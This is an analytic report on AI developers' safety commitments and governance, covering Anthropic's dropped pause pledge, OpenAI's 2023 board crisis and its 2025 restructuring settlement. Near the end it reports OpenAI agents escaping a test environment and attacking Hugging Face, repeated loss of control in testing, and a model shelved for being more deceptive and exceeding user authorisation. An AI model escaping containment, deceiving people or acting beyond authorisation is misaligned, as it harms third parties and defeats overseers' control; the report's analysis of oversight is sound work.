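Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models had become. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

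The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful developers will advance the frontier. The developer that stopped will also lose revenue and some of its influence over how others behave. On this view, a pause by one company could make the world less safe. The new policy puts more weight on publishing safety plans and risk reports, which at least give outsiders more to examine.

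The objection is that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. Competition was one of the main reasons to want a commitment in advance, since a company in a close race can always argue for continuing. A pause that applies only when Anthropic is well ahead applies when stopping would hurt the company least. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

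Both sides may be right. Stopping alone might achieve little, and a promise to do so might never have been believable for that reason. A pledge to pause if rivals did the same would require less sacrifice from each company, but each would need to know whether the others had really stopped, perhaps through outside evaluators working inside the companies.

Under the OpenAI Charter, falling behind a careful competitor is a reason for OpenAI to stop and assist it, whereas under the new condition in Anthropic's policy, lacking a clear lead is a reason to carry on. If several developers are roughly level, neither text is likely to make any of them stop.

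### How often companies keep voluntary commitments

These cases are all prominent, and journalists have more reason to write about a company that drops a promise than about one that keeps it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairer picture because it uses the same method to score every one of the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, marking AI-generated content and reporting what models can and can't do.

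The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the disagreements through discussion.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
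| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Nine other companies | Between 37% and 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The leading developers did much better, so AI companies do not simply ignore what they sign. Apple joined in July 2024 and so had less time than the others.

Companies did best on commitments that suited them anyway. All 16 published information about what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models directly. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none scored full marks.

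A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. For most of the commitments, companies had never promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scoring was also generous in places. Some companies got credit for marking AI-generated images and audio even though they had no models that made either. A company could also earn a point for a helpful step even if its other actions worked against the same commitment. Wang and colleagues add that it is unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour.

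Twenty companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. Eight of the twenty had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework is much easier than abandoning a model, and each company sets its own thresholds, so the other twelve have yet to show that they would keep the harder part of the promise.

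Neither set of commitments involved giving up control of a company or a share of its profits. The White House scores are therefore only a limited guide to how a developer would behave when a handover was due.

### Restraint that cost something

Developers have sometimes stuck to limits that nobody could have forced them to keep. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards that its scaling policy required, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), even though it could have changed the policy.

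In February 2026, the same month it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Desmarais reports that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February.

Anthropic gave up a powerful customer to keep its limits on military use, which is hard to explain if its principles are only marketing. But the refusal also led some users to boycott ChatGPT in favour of Claude. By April Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Losing government business hurt, but Anthropic could still train its next model, which it couldn't have done during a pause.

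Self-imposed limits may therefore hold best when breaking them would upset staff and customers, and when the company can keep them and still compete. A promise to hand over power may meet neither condition when it comes due, and keeping it would mean giving up the position the developer had competed for.

### Changing a promise without anyone's consent

People noticed some of these changes only because the law requires charities to publish their tax returns, which let Willison compare nine years of OpenAI's mission statements. Evidence that companies publish voluntarily is less dependable. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire old web pages or bury important documents deep in their sites. OpenAI's duty to California to keep the Charter online therefore helps people notice changes, even though it doesn't oblige OpenAI to carry out everything in the text.

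OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need an outsider's permission to publish new principles, shorten a mission statement on a tax return or remove a pledge to pause. Their decisions show how developers behave when they can amend a promise alone, but not what would have happened if somebody else had held a veto. Anthropic's argument about competition might have persuaded an independent trustee to agree to the change, and an attorney general might have lacked the expertise to object.

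The end of OpenAI's profit cap is a first indication of how much it can matter that a developer needs others' consent to change a promise. Before restructuring, OpenAI had to renegotiate with its investors and satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It still removed the cap, but the attorneys general obtained commitments in return.

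## Did the nonprofit control OpenAI before the restructuring?

Before the attorneys general stepped in, the main restraint on OpenAI's leaders was the nonprofit's board. OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit business, and the legal documents largely support this for 2019 to 2025. But when the board used its most important power and dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him then left the board.

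### A charity with expensive plans

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the people who built it would earn as much as the staff of a successful startup. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, includes the message.

OpenAI (2024) published more of the founders' emails during its legal fight with Musk. They show that by November 2015 Altman was planning a Delaware nonprofit whose board would include himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board's approval before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. OpenAI still launched as a charity that December. Its articles of incorporation,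 quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, bar it from working for "the private gain of any person".

By 2017 the founders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing. That summer they agreed with Musk that the next step was a for-profit company, and they began to negotiate over who would control it.

### The founders' dispute of 2017

Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, be chief executive and control the company at first. He described this control as temporary. In an email that September, he proposed that investors in his round appoint four directors and the other founders three. The board would then grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 he would have about a quarter of the votes.

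The weak point was the rule for adding directors. Musk proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new one, so any two could block an addition. Since he would choose four of the first seven, he could lose control only if his own appointees voted to add directors.

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that Musk's proposal gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but they feared that as the company got closer to AGI he would keep "absolute control of the company despite current intent to the contrary". They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job.

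The founders described this commitment problem well. They thought Musk's intentions might change once he had the power, though they didn't accuse him of lying about them, and they wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator even by choice. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told a jury that Musk said he needed control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, so he had a reason to tell it this way. Musk's lawyers say new investment would have diluted his majority. But the voting rule in Musk's own email gave the founders good reason to worry, whatever he said in conversation.

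Musk had also argued that the founders' greatest protection was their freedom to leave. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, because they thought a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it.

They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and that his reasons kept changing. (Altman explained at the trial that he had been thinking about running for governor.) They admitted that they themselves had avoided the question of control because they were content with the shares they expected to receive.

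Musk replied nine minutes later that the discussions were over and he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. OpenAI has said that he had already withheld money during the talks, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries in the meantime. The nonprofit had no shareholders, but a large donor could put it under severe pressure.

Musk wanted the other founders to commit to the nonprofit, but they were still attracted to a for-profit. One founder wrote privately that if they made that commitment and set up a "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". A judge quoted the note in a ruling described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI answers that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit but were willing to continue as a nonprofit if it could raise enough money. Musk left the board in February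 2018, and OpenAI announced its for-profit company 13 months later.

### How the 2019 structure worked

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company and its chief executive through the nonprofit.

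Investors had no vote on how OpenAI was managed (Fortune, 2025). They couldn't elect the nonprofit's directors, who chose new directors themselves. Investors' agreements opened with a rule, in a large purple box, that the Charter came before their returns. A later version, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), warned them that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research.

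OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. In March 2019 the board had eight members, three of whom worked for OpenAI.

This was a serious attempt to keep directors' financial interests from influencing the board's decisions, but a director without shares could still be the chief executive or a friend of the chief executive. Altman, the chief executive, sat on the board. He says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, although he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup fund he used to run.

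Investors also had more power than the phrase "no vote" suggests. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describing what Microsoft received for the $1 billion it invested that year. OpenAI needed the limited partners' approval for "Major Decisions", including changing the company's structure, merging it or dissolving it. The limited partners voted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could veto these decisions.

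This veto meant that the nonprofit couldn't reorganise its own company without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft used this position when it negotiated the 2025 restructuring. The veto didn't let Microsoft choose a chief executive or stop the board from dismissing one. The board also had a strong power over Microsoft, because under the terms in force before the restructuring it could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from later models.

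### What the board knew before November 2023

OpenAI's board could supervise its chief executive, Sam Altman, only if it knew what he was doing. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Toner testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman called the release a research preview that used existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about this release.

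Microsoft, by contrast, was in close touch with Altman. Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in her notes that the goal people inside the company cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman considered this target important for securing Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. In January 2023 Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, when he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT. Nadella said sooner was better. Asking an investor's opinion is normal, but Altman was consulting Microsoft about when to charge for a product that two of OpenAI's directors had first heard of on social media.

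Several witnesses at the 2026 trial explained why the board had lost confidence in Altman. Sutskever confirmed that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document on what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley, in a recorded deposition, described real doubts about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

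Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he regretted the misunderstandings. The court never decided who was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. But even if Altman did nothing wrong, McCauley's testimony shows that the 2019 design was weak because the directors depended on the chief executive for much of the information they needed to judge him.

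### Five days in November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, four of the six directors told Murati that they were about to dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. The four were Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They planned to remove the other two directors, Altman and Brockman, from the board.

At noon California time on Friday, they told Altman he was fired and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati had warned Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes earlier. Brockman lost his board seat and resigned from the company within hours. OpenAI's head of research and several other researchers also resigned that day.

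By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team of about 750 people, and matching their pay and the OpenAI equity they had yet to receive, would cost about $25 billion, an average of about $33 million each. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman.

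Fortune (2023) reported on Monday that more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Sutskever had changed sides by then. According to Calcalist, he later testified that he believed the company would otherwise "be destroyed".

The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. No deal followed, and Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea. In 2019 OpenAI had said it would be willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors received nothing. The merger with Anthropic might have been of that kind, but the directors considered it because OpenAI was in crisis.

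On Tuesday, while Altman negotiated his return, he and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors by text message. Nadella opposed two candidates and later testified that this was because of their ties to competitors. GeekWire reported from an unredacted copy of the messages that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded "Strong strong no" to one of the two, former Google Cloud head Diane Greene. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. When Nadella was asked in court why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

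That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board's three members were the software executive Bret Taylor, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

### Formal and effective power

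In November 2023, the board's *formal power* turned out to be very different from its *effective power*. Its formal power was what the law and OpenAI's documents allowed it to do, and its effective power was what it could do and still have a working company afterwards.

| | Formal power | Practical leverage in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | Could dismiss the chief executive and choose new directors | Needed staff, computing and money that it couldn't compel anyone to provide |
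| Microsoft | Could veto mergers and changes of structure, but had no vote on directors or the chief executive | Supplied computing and capital, and could hire the staff |
| Employees | Had no say over the board | Could leave together |
| Altman | Had one board seat, until the others removed him | Had the support of most of the staff and of Microsoft |

The employees' threat was believable because Microsoft had made it easy to carry out. Someone who resigns in protest normally gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares, and can't be sure that colleagues will follow. Microsoft promised to cover both losses and gave everyone the same place to go. Sutskever and Brockman had argued in 2017 that the freedom to leave would matter little once the company was on track to AGI, but six years later it determined who ran OpenAI.

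The board could legally have refused to give in. The nonprofit's mission didn't require OpenAI to build AGI itself, so losing the business wouldn't necessarily have meant failing in that mission. But if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would probably have continued similar work at a company that no charity controlled. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. By holding out, the directors might have kept their authority over a company with few staff left and lost any influence over the people building the technology.

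OpenAI's board could tell the company what to do, but the company's money came from Microsoft and other investors. The English Parliament after 1688, by contrast, controlled taxes that the king needed.

The directors' formal power did win them some concessions. Altman came back without his board seat, which he didn't regain until 2024, and D'Angelo kept his. Altman also accepted an investigation into his dismissal. Summers joined the board even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought he was "too risky". Altman told Microsoft's executives that the terms were "bullshit" but that he would accept them to save the company. He would have had no reason to accept them if the old board had been powerless.

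### Weak control, or control badly used?

On the simplest reading, the nonprofit's control failed the first time anyone relied on it. The chief executive helped choose the people who would supervise him, with advice from the company's largest investor. Fortune (2023) wrote the day after the announcement that it "looks like the money won". Altman came close to agreeing on a podcast in 2024, when he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers played the clip at the trial. OpenAI's lawyer then had Altman clarify that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, so every step was formally the board's decision.

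The other reading is that the board had real control and used it badly. It gave its interim chief executive less than a day to prepare and its main supplier of computing a few minutes. It had a 52-page document about Altman's conduct but offered the public one vague phrase. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup". If so, employees were hearing a dramatic story from the two men and almost nothing from the board.

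Dismissing a chief executive who misleads the board is a normal use of a charity board's powers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said that it is appropriate for a board to remove a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. Many employees might have accepted such a decision if the directors had explained it better, with evidence, and had a respected successor ready.

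However, the people who knew most about the board's reasons didn't stand by its decision. Sutskever, who had written the 52-page document, reversed his position within days. Murati shared some of his concerns, but Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that as interim chief executive she pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Neither needed a fuller explanation. Sutskever changed his mind because he feared for the company, and once most of the staff had threatened to leave, a longer public statement wouldn't have removed that fear. It could have helped only by preventing the revolt.

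Consulting Microsoft first would have had its own problems. Nadella might have stayed neutral if the directors had explained themselves in advance, but he might also have objected or warned Altman. And if the board needed its largest investor's approval to safely dismiss the chief executive, that investor effectively had the vote that the 2019 structure was supposed to deny it.

So the board's mistakes probably made the collapse faster and more complete, but the board was already weak because it could use its main power only if the staff and Microsoft would tolerate the result. Their tolerance became harder to get as OpenAI grew. The board's legal powers over the chief executive stayed much the same, but far more people stood to lose money if it used them. By late 2023, OpenAI had about seven times as many employees as in 2019, many with valuable equity, and Microsoft had committed about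 $13 billion.

The episode also makes it harder to count on staff to restrain a powerful developer. OpenAI's employees had enormous leverage, and they used it against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. They may have been right to, given how little the board had told them. Some employees also worried about what followed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team, which had been particularly concerned about concentrations of power.

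If AI systems do most of the research and staff lose leverage as a result, a future board could become stronger, because it could dismiss a chief executive without losing the ability to build anything. But the directors would still need people to carry out their orders, including whoever controls access to the models, and would still depend on the companies that supply the computing.

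## What did the 2025 restructuring settlement secure, and has it held?

After Altman returned in November 2023, the nonprofit still had the legal power to run OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would end that power. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a charity working in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025. In October it reached a settlement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, under which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of the business.

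### Why OpenAI changed its plan

The December plan would have left the nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The directors of the business would have had to do no more than balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and OpenAI hadn't committed to making the charity's mission the new company's purpose. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their power over the business, because the charity would no longer have controlled it.

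OpenAI's need for money was growing fast. By October 2025, Altman put its financial obligations over the next few years at $1.4 trillion and called a stock market listing "the most likely path", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Investors who provide money on that scale usually want some say in how the company is run, or at least directors who must consider their interests.

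Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the conversion came out. Her office hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Former OpenAI employees and a coalition of charities and unions campaigned against the plan. Musk asked a federal court to block it, but a judge refused in March 2025.

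The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has an interest in claiming credit, but its account is plausible because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, while campaigners could only argue.

OpenAI's leaders may also have had their own reasons for giving the nonprofit its powers. In February 2025, when Musk was trying to take over the company, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off an unwanted bid. As Not For Private Gain points out, the nonprofit later received much the same powers. Besides protecting the mission from investors, they can also protect management.

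The reversal in May left the terms open. In September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about reports linking chatbots to suicides. They urged the company to "amplify safety" while the talks continued, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* (2025). Bonta's office signed an agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring.

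### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice (2025) published its memorandum with OpenAI in full. Delaware obtained very similar commitments.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The business needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or its material assets, or creates most kinds of new shares with a vote on directors.

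On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a risky model would cost $5 billion in sales, they must ignore that loss when deciding whether to delay it. But when deciding how to lobby a legislature, they can weigh profit against the mission, as the directors of any public benefit corporation can. Not For Private Gain criticizes this gap because a company can do a lot to weaken outside restraints through lobbying.

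The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation rather than the business. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The exact scope of these powers is hard to judge from outside because they depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment.

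The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the business. He can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. This is an improvement on 2022, when two directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But this clause doesn't entitle Kolter to see anything that managers keep from the directors of the business.

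The Foundation can also ask the business for staff, research and access to models, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A committee of part-time directors could use this right to get expert help checking what managers tell them.

The commitments differ in how long they last and in how easily OpenAI could satisfy them without changing much.

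| Commitment | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them | As long as the Foundation holds its Class N share | The Foundation's board can give up the share |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | No end date | The memorandum has no full list of the questions this covers |
| The safety committee can halt a release | No end date | California gets notice of major changes to the committee's authority, but no explicit veto |
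| A second director, besides Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board | Due within a year | One seat is enough, however large the board grows |
| California gets 21 days' notice of a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | No end date | OpenAI has to give notice, but doesn't need California's consent |
| The business reports publicly on its progress towards the mission | At least once a year | The memorandum sets no detailed standard for the reports |
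| Senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a Foundation committee does so twice a year | No end date | The public doesn't see what they discuss |

If California and OpenAI disagree about any of these commitments, the Superior Court in San Francisco decides. The memorandum sets no fine for breaking them, and a breach doesn't automatically undo the restructuring. California would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply, or use its wider powers over charities.

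The 21 days' notice matters mainly because it gives the attorney general time to go to court before a change takes effect. The Foundation must pay for any experts the office needs to review the change, which partly answers the worry that a rich company could overwhelm a public office. However, the memorandum provides this money only for those reviews, not for checking day to day whether OpenAI's safety committee is doing its job.

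### How the Class N share separates control from ownership

The Foundation holds Class N, a special class of stock in OpenAI's business that carries the right to appoint its directors. The Foundation also owns ordinary shares, which gave it about 26% of the business at the time of the restructuring. Microsoft owned about 27% but can't appoint any directors.

This arrangement suits a company that keeps raising money, because issuing new shares lowers the Foundation's percentage of OpenAI but doesn't change its right to appoint directors. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. It could therefore spend its wealth on grants without giving up its power over the business.

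Shareholders do have one way to push back, which is to remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation chooses the replacements, so shareholders can't install directors they prefer. But a director who wants to put the mission first still has to consider that investors might vote to remove him.

The Foundation's ordinary shares make it harder for investors to remove the directors it appoints. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. If the Foundation had sold all its shares, about 67% would be enough. Selling shares to pay for grants would not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but it would make those directors easier for investors to remove.

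In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public listing with the US securities regulator. It said it hadn't decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Bracy and Aguilar, whose coalition is critical of OpenAI, want the regulator to make the company explain to investors what control by a charity could cost them. Clear warnings would also help the Foundation, because investors who knew the terms when they bought shares would have less reason to complain if it later put safety before profit.

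### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation can appoint and remove the business's directors, but how independently it uses that power depends on who sits on its own board. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation board member except Kolter was also a director of the business. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation's control would mean very little if these people were loyal mainly to the business.

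In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince, executives from banking and finance, joined both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests, and later advised the US government on AI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the board of the business.

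That distinction matters because OpenAI had promised to have a second Foundation-only director within a year, and Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline. The California text refers to "one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), which could mean that somebody already on the board in October 2025 had to leave the board of the business. Delaware's version requires two directors who don't serve on both boards, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

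OpenAI could also have met the deadline by appointing someone less independent than Christiano. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Still, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. If a simple majority decides, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the votes of four of those nine to remove a director of the business. Those four would be acting against a colleague from their other board, and possibly against a decision they had helped make there.

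Having the same people on both boards has advantages. The Foundation's directors know more about the business than outsiders would, and the two boards are less likely to work against each other. OpenAI also agreed to train the directors each year in the separate duties they owe to each board. But the business's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide that training, and it does not remove the conflict between a director's two roles.

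Campaigners critical of the deal published an *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026, a year after it was made. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on control of the boards but not the intent. This seems fair about the number of directors, but it gives little weight to whom OpenAI chose.

The campaigners also object to directors' business interests. They write that about two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't forbid such deals, so the contract doesn't by itself show a breach. Such interests make the test of independence important, because most directors of the business must be independent and its board decides which of them qualify.

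The report card is less reliable about what OpenAI promised on safety. The memorandum doesn't require the Foundation to staff and resource its safety committee properly, although the campaigners write that it does. Their complaint that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years is better founded. Those losses matter because the committee depends on people inside the company to notice problems and report them.

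### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's autonomous AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only after Hugging Face told it.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month he served an investigative subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents at OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the business.

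The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told the department that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

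OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incidents, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He added that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

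The lawsuit shows that the attorney general who cleared the restructuring is willing to sue OpenAI, even though the state benefits financially from AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that these companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

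California's lawsuit is weaker evidence that the settlement itself works, because the state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than for breach of the memorandum. It could have brought such a case against a company that had never signed a memorandum. Those laws also offer remedies that the memorandum lacks. California wants the court to change how OpenAI operates, take away profits from any unlawful conduct and impose $2,500 in penalties on each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

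The dispute over information bears more directly on the settlement, because OpenAI had promised regular meetings at which the attorney general's office would get "timely information about its operations". A company can easily attend meetings without being candid, and if the state's account is right, these meetings didn't give the office what it needed to understand the most serious safety failure of the year.

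The attack also showed that the power to stop a release is not enough to prevent an accident. The memorandum is most specific about the committee's power to halt a release, but OpenAI was still testing these models internally when they attacked Hugging Face. The committee's responsibilities include model development, so it could have asked for better containment. It is not publicly known whether it did so before July.

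### Has the Foundation ever overruled management?

There is no publicly known case of the Foundation or its safety committee overruling OpenAI's managers since the restructuring. The closest candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. News that OpenAI had cancelled the release came out on 28 September.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra 6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. It was more deceptive and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision to scrap the model but calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company shouldn't make it alone. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News, 2026) also attributes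 the decision to the company.

The available evidence suggests that managers shelved the model themselves. This reflects well on their judgment, since they gave up a product just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. But it doesn't show that the committee could have stopped them if they had wanted to release it.

The committee may still have influenced decisions privately. Managers who expect it to reject a model have a reason to withdraw the model first, so an influential committee might never issue a public veto. A committee that approves everything wouldn't issue one either, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by counting public vetoes.

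### Is the Foundation's control real?

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" on the day of the settlement. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023, although that attempt's failure arguably supports his broader point.

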